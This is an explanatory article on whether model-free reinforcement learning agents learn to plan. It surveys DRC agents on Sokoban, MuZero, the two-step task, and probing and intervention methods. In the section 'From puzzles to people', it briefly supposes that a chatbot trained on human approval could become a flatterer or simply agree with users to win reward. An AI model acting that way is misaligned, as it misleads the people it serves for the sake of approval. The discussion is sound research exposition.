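# Planning and world models inside agents trained without a model

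## Model-free agents, planning and world models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Whatever the agent acts upon, such as a board game or a warehouse floor, is its environment. The designers of a model-free agent give it no description of how its environment works, no component for predicting it and no instruction to plan. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Since 2019, researchers have described model-free agents that behave as though they look several moves ahead, although this kind of training might be expected to produce only reflexes. Researchers have since examined the inside of some of these agents' networks and found what look like plans. What these findings show depends on how "plan" and "model" are defined.

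### States, rewards and values

The environment is always in some state, which in a board game is the position of every piece. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into an action. In modern agents, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action.

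The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, so a good move may pay nothing for a long time. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, write the return from time t as

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. With γ at 0.97, a reward of 10 that lies twenty moves away counts for about 5.4 now. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. A Q-value is slightly more specific: it is the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state. An agent with perfect Q-values for the best possible play would need no foresight, because it could take whichever action had the highest number. The foresight would already be in the numbers.

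Model-free training adjusts an agent's outputs directly from experience. The agent that Guez and colleagues trained has two outputs, a policy and an estimate of value. Training makes a move more likely in similar situations when it leads to a higher return than the estimate, and less likely when the return is lower. The procedure never scores the network on what the board will look like after a move. "Model-free" therefore describes how people built and trained an agent, and leaves open what the network has learned.

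### An agent with a model: MuZero

Model-based agents, by contrast, have an explicit component for predicting what actions lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example, DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero looks ahead using three learned functions rather than the rules of the game. The first turns the observations so far into an internal state. The second, the dynamics function, takes an internal state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward and a new internal state. The third takes an internal state and returns a value estimate and a set of promising moves.

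MuZero uses these three functions to simulate moves without making them. It starts from the current position, picks a move, applies the dynamics function, then picks another, building a branching tree of possible futures. It spends more effort on the branches that look better. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search, and MuZero runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It then selects its real move according to how often the search visited each option. With this search, MuZero matched the superhuman strength of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi.

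MuZero's internal states are trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves. They need not match the real board, and may not contain enough information to reconstruct it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) explain in *MuZero*, a plain-language account of the system, that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

Two of the experiments show what search contributes to MuZero. In the first, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search, replaced the training objective with a model-free one that learns Q-values, and trained the resulting agent on Ms. Pacman. It learned much more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a far lower score. In the second, they increased a fully trained MuZero's time per move in Go from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds. This added more than 1,000 points on the Elo scale of playing strength,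 roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. When MuZero appeared, the best model-free agents outperformed most other methods on Atari games but were far weaker in chess and Go, so it was natural to conclude that precise look-ahead needs a built-in model.

### Sokoban

Much of the evidence against that conclusion comes from Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game in which a figure walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The figure moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks the box, neither it nor the figure moves. Any box may go on any target.

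In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner is therefore stuck permanently, and if the corner is not a target, the player has lost, though they may not run out of things to try for another fifty moves. A box against a wall can slide along it but never leave it. Many mistakes in Sokoban look harmless when made but are irreversible.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use 8×8 levels with four boxes and four targets. The agent loses 0.01 for every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. An attempt ends after about 120 steps. The agent can earn an immediate point by filling the nearest target, even when this blocks the way to the others.

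Sokoban is also hard in a formal sense. Culberson's *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (April 1997) showed how to build a level that imitates a computer with limited memory and can be solved exactly when that computer halts and accepts its input. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no one knows a fast general method for them. The theorem explains why Sokoban has no known general shortcut, but it concerns levels of unlimited size. Small levels, such as eight-by-eight ones, need not be hard, because a conventional search program can exhaust them.

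Even a small board has too many possible positions for an agent to rely on memory. In a level with forty open squares, four boxes and the figure can be arranged in about 3.3 million ways, and the next level has different walls. Guez and colleagues trained on as many as 900,000 computer-generated levels and then tested on levels the agent had not seen. An agent that had only stored a move for every position it had seen would have no stored move for almost any position in a new level. They chose procedurally generated environments for this reason. An agent that does well in them must have learned something more general than a list of moves, but what it learned could still fall far short of planning.

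### Representing, modelling and planning

People who find structure inside an agent tend to call it a "world model". The phrase is used for at least two quite different findings, and readers often take it to mean a third.

The weakest claim is that the agent represents the present state. The network's activity encodes how things are now, for example that a box is on the third square of the second row and that a target two squares to its right is empty. This is unremarkable in Sokoban, since the input contains the whole board. It is more interesting when the agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to remember the rest.

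A transition model is information about what would follow each action. In Sokoban, for example, an agent has one if its activity or its choices contain the fact that stepping right into a particular box will push it one square right, or that the same step will change nothing if there is a wall behind the box. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reserve the term "world model" for this kind of information. They define a world model as any approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Sokoban has no element of chance, so each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. The definition covers even actions the agent would never choose, so a player who knows only what good moves lead to has only part of the model.

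Planning means using such information to decide how to act. Suppose a box could reach its target through a short corridor or by a longer route. An agent plans if it works out the short route, finds that the box would jam at the bend, switches to the longer route, and then walks to the side of the box where it must stand to start that route.

A stored table of boards and moves represents states but doesn't predict what follows from a move. An agent could also have accurate information about what its moves do and never use it when choosing. Planning does require predictions, but they may be patchy or abstract. MuZero plans in the fullest sense, yet its internal states need not correspond to real boards. So a researcher who recovers the positions of the boxes from a network still has to show that the network represents how boxes move, and that it uses this information to plan.

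### Two definitions of planning

Guez and colleagues define planning by its effects. They note that most definitions in the field require explicit deliberation with a model, and they object with a thought experiment in which a deep network is trained on examples until it copies a planner's moves almost perfectly. A definition based on mechanism might have to deny that this network is, in effect, planning, even though nobody could tell it from the planner by watching their moves.

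They prefer what they call a behaviourist approach and look for three signs of planning. A planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, because it works out an answer when it meets them. It should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of chess take fewer examples to learn than the value of every chess position. It should also make good use of extra time to think, especially when a wrong move can't be undone. Their own agent, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network, showed all three signs to some degree without any built-in model.

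The thought experiment has a close counterpart in practice. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search in Atari games to a single simulation, so that the program chose its moves from the policy network alone, and it still played well. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of the search during training. On the behaviourist view, the network then deserves some of the credit for planning.

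Bush and colleagues study what happens inside the agent. They call a sequence of possible future actions a plan. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use the results to help choose its actions. This is close to the usual definition in reinforcement learning, except that the agent doesn't need an explicit world model as long as it predicts the consequences of its actions somehow. They point out that classical AI research and neuroscience define planning in much the same way. Their definition covers planning at the moment of decision, but excludes using a model only during training to improve a policy.

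On this view, whether the copycat network plans depends on how it chooses its moves, which only an examination of the network could reveal. It plans if learning to copy a planner has led it to develop a search of its own, but not if it goes straight from board to move without considering any alternative, however well it plays.

The internal definition is harder to apply, especially its middle condition, because it is not obvious what evaluation looks like in a grid of numbers. It is still the more useful of the two for predicting what an agent will do somewhere new. Two agents can have identical records on every test so far and then behave differently when a wall moves, if one was forecasting and the other was relying on a regularity that no longer holds.

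The second kind of agent is the main rival explanation for any apparent planning in a model-free network. Bush and colleagues ask whether the agent plans or whether its behaviour is the product of complicated learned heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing a move based on features of the current board. Examples include never pushing a box into a corner that has no target, filling the target at the far end of a corridor before the one at its mouth, and leaving a box alone if it is the only thing keeping a passage open. A large network has room for thousands of such rules, and training by reward would favour every one that helped.

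Rules like these concern local patterns, so they also work on levels the agent has never seen. Success on new levels is therefore much better evidence against memorization than against heuristics. A player who fills the far target first appears to have thought about the near one, but may only have learned to fill far targets first. An agent that plans, unlike one that follows heuristics, forecasts where a particular box will go on the current board and uses that forecast to choose its move. Checking for such a forecast requires examining the network's internals.

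### How researchers look inside

The DRC is a recurrent network, which means it carries part of its internal activity from one round of computation into the next and combines it with any new input. An ordinary feedforward network starts afresh with each input. The carried-over activity gives the DRC a memory and lets it keep computing when no new input arrives, since each round can start from the results of the last. The DRC can run several rounds before each move, so it is a natural place to look for a plan that forms step by step.

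The agent's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers use a linear probe to test whether those numbers contain a given fact, such as whether the agent will cross a certain square later in the game. They record the activity at each step of many games and label each record with the correct answer. Then they fit weights so that a weighted sum of the activity predicts the label, and they test the predictions on games not used for fitting. If the predictions are accurate, the activity contains the information in an easily readable form.

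Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself from a description of the board. Its success then wouldn't show that the agent represents the answer. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training the same sort of probe on the raw board and comparing the scores.

A probe can accurately read information from a network even when that information has no effect on what the network does. To test for an effect, researchers intervene by changing the network's activity during a game and checking whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. Bush and colleagues take the weights w that a probe has learned for some planned move and add them to the activity g at one square of the board, so that g becomes g + w. If the agent uses that part of its activity to choose its moves, it should now follow the altered plan. Random changes to a network can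 also alter its behaviour, so they repeat the procedure with random weights of similar size. The evidence is convincing if the probe's weights cause a specific change of route that the random weights seldom produce.

### An older dispute

Researchers debated whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal model well before anyone trained a DRC. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) argued for building robots from many parallel parts, each connecting perception directly to action. The parts interact mainly with the world rather than with one another, and the robot keeps no central description of its surroundings. Brooks's group ran mobile robots of this kind unsupervised in ordinary offices. Richens and colleagues summarise his position as the view that the world is its own best model, and they think the success of model-free agents has largely confirmed it.

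Brooks's position was narrower than its slogan. *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), a historical review, quotes his later complaint that critics thought he wanted no representation at all. In the quoted passages, he disputes traditional AI's assumption that a system needs an objective model of the world, with separate entities that it identifies and tracks over time. A network's few useful forecasts about nearby squares are quite different from such a model.

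Schmidhuber was pursuing the opposite programme at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) describes a pair of recurrent networks. A controller chose the actions, and a second network learned to predict the controller's next inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" signals that served as the reward. Training then worked backwards through the predictions to find changes to the controller that would reduce pain. Schmidhuber suggested running the networks for two or three rounds per step of the outside world in difficult environments, much as the DRC does. The paper also refers to a companion report on using such a pair of networks to plan ahead. The experiments were small (balancing a pole on a cart, learning to act as a simple memory switch), and a hand-built perfect model gave better results than a learned one on the harder version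 of the pole task.

Schmidhuber designed agents with a world model, and Brooks deliberately left it out. Neither approach covers the case where the designer leaves the model out but training produces one anyway. Model-free agents that plan would be an example, and they would be awkward for both camps because the agent apparently needs a model even though the designer doesn't have to build one in.

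### From puzzles to people

The question matters in practice because many AI systems now learn partly from human approval. For example, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Often a reward model, a second network trained to predict the ratings, stands in for the people. The chatbot's reward depends on its judges somewhat as a Sokoban agent's reward depends on walls and boxes, though nobody has to give the chatbot a theory of those judges.

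The same three claims apply to a chatbot. It might represent a user's present state, for example that she is a beginner and in a hurry. It might have a transition model that predicts how she would react to a blunt correction or a compliment. And it might plan, choosing its words by the reaction it predicts. Representing the user's state would make the chatbot a better tutor. Planning could also make it a better tutor, or it could make it a skilled flatterer, depending on whether the answers that win approval are also the ones that help.

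Even if reward alone can produce a model of a puzzle, it is unclear whether human approval alone can produce a model of people. Sokoban is small, fully visible and deterministic, and its rules never change. Most of what matters about people is hidden, and they differ from one another and change their minds. A model of them would be much harder to learn, and a crude rule such as "agree with the user" might earn most of the available reward without one.

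## Testing behaviour with extra thinking time and unfamiliar puzzles

The simplest way to look for planning is to watch an agent play. In 2019, Guez and colleagues watched their DRC agent for the three signs they expected of a planner: success in unfamiliar situations, learning from little data, and better play with more time to think. Much of the later work on planning in model-free agents uses the same network.

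### The DRC agent

Before each move, the agent receives a picture of the board. The Sokoban levels measure ten squares by ten, including the outer wall. An encoder made of two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, converts the picture into a grid of the same shape, with 32 numbers for each square.

These numbers go to a stack of recurrent modules called ConvLSTMs. An LSTM is a common recurrent component that holds a memory c and updates it through learned gates:

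c_new = f · c_old + i · u

h = o · tanh(c_new)

Here u is the proposed new content and h is the module's output. The gates f, i and o, each between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory the module keeps, how much new content it adds, and how much of the result it outputs. In a ConvLSTM the memory is a grid, and the filters that compute each square's update cover only that square and its eight neighbours, so the agent's memory has the same layout as the board.

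The stack has D modules, and the agent runs through the whole stack N times before it moves. If F is one pass through the stack, x the encoded picture and s the contents of all the memories, three passes give

s_new = F(F(F(s_old, x), x), x)

Each module in the stack has its own weights and reuses them on every pass, so extra passes add computation without adding parameters. Guez and colleagues call the network DRC(D, N), where D is the number of modules and N is the number of passes per move. Their main version, DRC(3,3), therefore makes nine module updates per move. The modules' memories carry over to the next move.

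Every module also sees the encoded picture directly, and the top module's output feeds back into the bottom one on the next pass. Another connection, called "pool-and-inject", gives every square a summary of the whole board. Without it, information could spread by only one square per module update, or nine squares per move. When Guez and colleagues removed this connection, the agent learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well.

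Finally, an ordinary layer of 256 units takes the whole grid as input and produces the agent's two outputs, the policy π (the "actor") and the value estimate v (the "critic"). After an action a that leads to return G, the training method, called actor-critic, shifts the policy's weights in proportion to (G − v)∇log π(a), where ∇log π(a) is the direction of weight change that makes a more likely.

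The DRC has no built-in mechanism for simulating or comparing moves, and its parts and training are standard. But its design suits grid puzzles unusually well. Sokoban's rules are the same on every square and involve only nearby squares, which suits a small filter sliding over a memory laid out like the board. The DRC solved 99% of test levels, while an ordinary LSTM with the same stacking and repetition but a flat memory solved 74%. On five Atari games, which aren't laid out in squares, the DRC clearly beat the flat LSTM in two and was about level in the others.

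### Success on unseen levels

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and several rivals on the same Sokoban levels and tested them on levels none of them had seen.

| Network | Planning structure built in | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
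| I2A ("imagination-augmented") | learned model that simulates 15 steps ahead | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | layers arranged as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | layers that spread values from square to square | 12% | 56% |

All three networks with planning structure did worse than a plain convolutional network, so Sokoban evidently doesn't require that structure. The comparison is a little unfair to them. The value iteration network had about 63,000 weights, while the DRC had more than a million. I2A had originally reached 90% with an environment model trained in advance and an unlimited supply of new levels. On a simpler task, finding a path across a 32×32 grid, the value iteration network solved 80% after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC, which later overtook it by a small margin.

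The 99% is also weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because most of the ordinary levels can be solved without carrying anything over from one move to the next. The ResNet, which has no memory, solved 96% of them. Guez and colleagues also trained a small DRC(1,1) and wiped its memory before every move, and it still solved about 95%.

To get harder puzzles, they built a "medium" set from new levels that this forgetful agent failed ten times out of ten, and a "hard" set from medium levels that a stronger DRC(3,3) also failed ten times. Their best agents solved 95% of medium levels and 80% of hard ones. A DRC(9,1), which has nine different modules and makes a single pass per move, eventually did slightly better on medium levels than the DRC(3,3), so repetition within a move isn't essential either. A conventional tree search that used a small DRC to suggest moves solved 94% of the hard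 levels but took ten hours, whereas the DRC(9,1) solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

### Fewer levels and more boxes

An agent can do well on new levels because it has practised on a huge number of similar ones. Guez and colleagues therefore cut the number of training levels from 900,000 to 10,000 and then to 1,000, letting the agents replay them many times. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while the gap for DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) memorized less, or at least relied less on memorization, even though it has somewhat more weights and does about three times as much computation.

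Agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on the levels they had practised. The paper's explanation is that a varied collection contains easy levels that teach an agent enough to attempt the harder ones. The agents learned from little data only in the sense that they needed few distinct puzzles, since they still took an enormous number of steps.

Guez and colleagues also tested agents trained with four boxes on levels with up to seven, on a board of the same size. Performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1), while I2A's had fallen by 34% in its designers' version of the test. Rules of thumb could still explain these results, since a rule such as keeping boxes out of corners works as well with seven boxes as with four.

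Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and tried it on larger boards. The agent's final layer accepts only a ten-by-ten grid, but the ConvLSTM stack can run on a grid of any size. So they replaced the final layer with simple read-outs of the next move at every square and combined these into one choice. The replacement chose the same move as the original layer about 78% of the time on medium levels. Using it, without retraining the stack, the agent solved 64 of 484 collected levels that were longer than ten squares in both directions. The largest had three to four times the area of the training boards.

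These successes are impressive for a network that had never seen a large board, but it failed 420 of the 484 larger levels. It also solved only 221 of 486 levels that fit within ten by ten, though some of those failures may come from the cruder final layer. In a series of levels with long zig-zag corridors, where the route is obvious to a person, it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 on, however much thinking time it had. A search program with enough time and memory wouldn't have a limit like this, so whatever the stack computes seems to have a limited range.

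### More time to think

Guez and colleagues tested extra thinking time by forcing trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture and the weights stayed the same during the wait. They tested five trained networks on 5,000 medium levels each, and the DRC solved about 5% more levels with the extra steps, while a flat LSTM did not improve.

The gain from extra thinking time can't come from a fixed table from boards to moves, because such a table would always give the same move for the same board. But the gain could have causes other than planning. The DRC's memory is empty when a level begins, and the first few steps may just fill it. The network might also use rules of thumb that take several passes to settle. For example, if it marks a box as stuck on one pass, it may need another to mark the neighbouring corridor as closed. Extra passes would then help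 even if the network never evaluated alternative courses of action.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised their agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and that the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, the agent without thinking time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one level, it moved a box in a way that cut another off from its target. After thinking, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both. The levels it solved only with more thinking also tended to have longer solutions.

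This is what one would expect if thinking lets the agent look past an immediate reward. There is less evidence that it searches. The amount of thinking a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. If the DRC does search, the levels that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for A*. Extra time also didn't always help. On some levels, the agent took a longer route after thinking, and there was one level it failed only when it had 32 or more steps to think.

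The size of the gain also changed during training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent for two billion steps, and most of the gain from extra thinking time had appeared by 70 million. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, even as the agent went from solving 48% of the medium levels at 100 million steps to 77% at the end. A small gain from forced thinking is therefore poor evidence against planning, because the agent may already be taking the time it needs.

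### Pacing

The DRC does take extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started, without touching a box. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 in their version of the game, so circling only lowers its score unless the delay is useful. They found 13,702 of these cycles on the medium levels, and most began within the first five steps.

Several experiments suggest that the agent walks in circles to gain time to think, rather than because it is confused. When the researchers made it think for six steps before moving at the start of a level, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another experiment, when the agent was about to begin a cycle, they made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent 30 steps or more, the length of a typical solution, on the same path it would have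 followed after the cycle.

The researchers also trained new agents that could choose to stand still, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 for each step spent standing, compared with 0.1 for a normal move. As the penalty for standing still fell, the agents did more of it, but the total number of steps they spent standing or circling stayed roughly constant. An agent that circled by accident would have no reason to switch to standing still when the penalty for it fell. Some cycles remained, and the researchers accept that a minority are probably accidents. They also excluded cycles after the last box was in place, because the agent circles until time runs out once it has made a level impossible.

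Training by reward alone therefore produced an agent that accepts a penalty for extra time to compute. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes a recurrent network whose designers gave it a similar option: it can accept a penalty to take a "mental action", such as recalling a memory, which leaves its surroundings unchanged. The DRC was given no such action and learned to pace instead. Pacing is probably the best behavioural evidence that the DRC's extra computation affects its choices, though it doesn't show what the agent computes. Taufeeque and colleagues had to decode the network's activity to argue that a plan improves during the delay.

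### The two-step task

Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with people and animals, and one of their standard tests, the two-step task, shows how badly behaviour can mislead. A subject first chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state a in 70% of trials and to state b in the rest, and action B does the reverse. The subject then makes a second choice in that state, which may or may not be rewarded. The chance of reward for each second choice drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning.

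Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free learning from planning. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands unexpectedly in b, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits A with the win and tends to choose it again. A planner that uses the transition probabilities switches to B, because b now has the higher estimated value and B usually leads there. Researchers measure how often the subject repeats its first choice after each kind of trial. If a reward makes repetition more likely after common transitions but less likely after rare ones, they conclude that the subject is using a model.

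Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, tested this inference by simulating agents whose strategies they knew. They first found that planning hardly helps in the original task, where their planner won on 55.7% of trials, a simple model-free agent on 55.8% and a random one on 50%. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* led to the same conclusion. Since this gives an animal little reason to plan, Akam and colleagues studied a version in which planning helps more. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, there was no second choice, and one state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with these probabilities swapping occasionally. Here the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free agent on 59.4%.

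But the simple agent now showed the sign of planning too, even though it ignored transitions completely. Suppose a is currently the rich state, so A is the right choice. A subject that chooses A has a 4% chance of a rare transition followed by a reward (0.2 × 0.2), and one that chooses B has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8). A reward after a rare transition is therefore a hint that the subject had just chosen wrongly. The agent mostly chose wrongly when it had no strong preference, and it was then likely to switch next time anyway. Akam and colleagues could remove this false signal by adding a term to the analysis for whether each choice had been correct.

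Two more sophisticated model-free strategies passed even the corrected test. One, the "reward-as-cue" agent, uses how one trial ended as a cue for the next. It learns to choose A after a reward in a or a failure in b, and B after a reward in b or a failure in a. It learns these four responses as habits and never predicts where an action leads. Analysing earlier trials can distinguish it from a planner, because only the most recent trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choices reflect several.

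The "latent-state" agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It uses recent results to estimate which state is currently rich, then responds to each possible estimate in a fixed way. Its choices reflect many past trials, and it won about as often as the planner. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting both strategies to the full sequence of choices and comparing the fits.

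This matters for model-free networks because some of them have passed the test. Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a small LSTM on a version of the two-step task using an actor-critic method. At each step, the network received its previous action and reward as inputs. After training, they froze its weights, so any further learning had to take place in its internal activity. In all eight training runs, the network behaved like a planner. An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), had reported the same pattern and found that performance fell to chance when the network couldn't see its rewards. It also warned, citing Akam and colleagues, that other interpretations were possible.

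Wang and colleagues (2018) also examined the influence of earlier trials and report that the result rules out one model-free alternative. This kind of analysis detects the reward-as-cue habit, but it does not distinguish a latent-state agent from one that plans. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and compared the candidate strategies against their choices. Planning and latent-state strategies both fitted the choices well overall, but only the latent-state strategy matched the networks' choice probabilities trial by trial, and longer training brought the networks closer to it. A good representation of the current state and a habit for each state appear to have been enough to produce the networks' choices.

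Others have tried to fix the task itself. The version in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reverses the transitions, so that action A starts leading mostly to state b. A reward in state a then no longer always favours the same next choice, and the old habits fail. A network could presumably learn a separate habit for each arrangement, but to use them it would have to track which action currently leads where, which is already a small transition model.

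### Which controls to run

The DRC experiments and the two-step task suggest an order for testing a new agent.

1. Check that foresight pays. Before testing the agent, compare a real planner with the best habit anyone can devise for the task. If they earn about the same, as in the original two-step task, neither success nor failure is informative.

2. Remove the memory by resetting the agent's internal state before every move. If it does nearly as well, as the small DRC did on ordinary Sokoban levels, the puzzles don't require a plan that persists between moves, though the agent might still work one out afresh each time. A large drop means that it relies on something it carries over, which could be a plan or merely a record of what it has seen.

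3. Train a weaker architecture on the same puzzles, such as a network with no recurrence or a flat memory. If it matches the agent, success on those puzzles isn't a sign of anything special about the agent. If it falls behind only on puzzles with tempting early mistakes, foresight becomes a better explanation than general competence.

4. Vary the thinking time and see which puzzles benefit. A gain spread evenly over all of them may be no more than the memory warming up. A gain concentrated where a greedy first move is fatal is more interesting. If there is no gain, look for pacing before concluding that the agent doesn't plan.

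5. Use unfamiliar levels, and change more than the layout. Success with new walls, more boxes or a larger board counts against memorization, but good rules of thumb can survive all of these. The most demanding version changes what an action leads to and gives the agent a chance to notice. An agent that then adjusts its choices at once, without trying each of them again, is using information about transitions. One that has to relearn them by trial and error was probably relying on a habit.

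## Decoding the agent's plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC agent because behaviour alone can't show what it computes while it stands still or walks in circles. They trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, until it solved 97.3% of new levels. Then they tried to find a plan in its memory, watch the plan form, and change it to see whether the agent's route would change too.

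### Choosing what to look for

A linear probe finds only what it is trained to find, so Bush and colleagues first had to decide what to look for. Since Sokoban's rules are local and the DRC's memory is laid out like the board, they guessed that the agent would store its plan as small facts about single squares. They chose two such facts to probe for. The "agent approach direction" of a square is the side from which the agent will next step onto it. The "box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means the event won't happen again before the level ends.

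The labels for the squares depend on what the agent does later, so they can't be assigned until the game is over. Suppose a box is on square X, with two empty squares, Y and Z, to its right. At move 10 the agent steps onto X from the left and pushes the box onto Y. At move 11 it steps onto Y and pushes the box onto Z. At move 25 it steps onto X again, this time from above.

At the start of this game, the labels for X are "left" for the agent's approach and "right" for the box. Y has the same labels, although it is still empty. After move 10, X's labels change to "up" and "never", because the agent will next arrive from above and won't push another box off X. After move 25, both are "never". A probe that gives the correct box label for Y at the start has found information about where a box will be ten moves later, not just about the current board.

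### Reading the plan

At each square, each of the agent's three layers holds a memory of 32 numbers, g. The probe has 32 weights for each of the five labels, or 160 in all. It computes a score for each label k,

l_k = w_k · g

and chooses the label with the highest score. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. They also trained a larger probe, with 1,440 weights, that sees a 3×3 block of squares.

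The researchers scored these probes by macro F1 rather than accuracy, which would be misleading. The published results imply that "never" is the correct box label for about nine squares in ten, so a probe that always output "never" would be about 90% accurate but useless. For each label, precision P is the share of the probe's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of squares with that label that the probe labels correctly. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), and the macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels. The always-"never" probe would score about 0.95 on "never" and zero on each of the four directions, for a macro F1 of about 0.19.

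These are the macro F1 scores for the probes and for the raw-board control, averaged from the scores the researchers report for each label:

| What the probe reads | Agent approach, one square | Agent approach, 3×3 | Box push, one square | Box push, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
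| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The wider view doubles the control's score but adds much less to the scores of probes that read the agent's memory. The agent therefore seems to store each fact about its plan mostly at the square that fact concerns.

A high score could still come from the probe's own learning. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorizing them. They subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe and call the difference selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, warns that when selectivity is low, the probe may have exploited irrelevant features. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes tend to be selective and non-linear ones don't.

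Bush and colleagues relied on the raw-board control and the small size of their probes rather than on random labels. Small size is a good defence here because a probe that receives only 32 numbers from one square, without access to its answers for the others, can't trace a route across the board. Yet when the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined into continuous paths from boxes to targets, and the probe can't have supplied that continuity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar principle to a language model agent. Its decoder predicts all the steps of a plan at once, because a decoder with access to its earlier predictions might use them to build the plan itself.

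The raw-board control is less convincing. In its one-square form, its only input is what the square holds, such as a wall, a box or a target, and nobody would expect that to reveal a route. The gap between 0.25 and 0.93 shows that the network has computed something useful about each square, but this might be a plan or only something correlated with one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can score above chance on a concept the network lacks. The probe's accuracy started at chance and rose as the concept became more correlated with another feature that the network did contain. In Sokoban, the direction of a box's next push is correlated with the direction of the nearest target and with which sides of the box are open.

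Results on harder levels make that explanation less likely. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on their own DRC(3,3), using levels that an agent can't solve by greedily filling targets. Their box probe, which read all three layers, had an F1 score of 86.4% and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. On such levels, the direction of the nearest target would be a poor predictor of moves that far ahead.

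### Other ways to store a plan

Bush and colleagues also checked whether they had chosen the right concepts. When they had the probes predict only whether the agent would visit a square or push a box off it, without the direction, the scores rose only slightly, so the directions are in the memory too. When they had the probes predict how the agent would leave a square, or from where a box would arrive, the one-square probes did somewhat worse. This fits the rules of the game, in which the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

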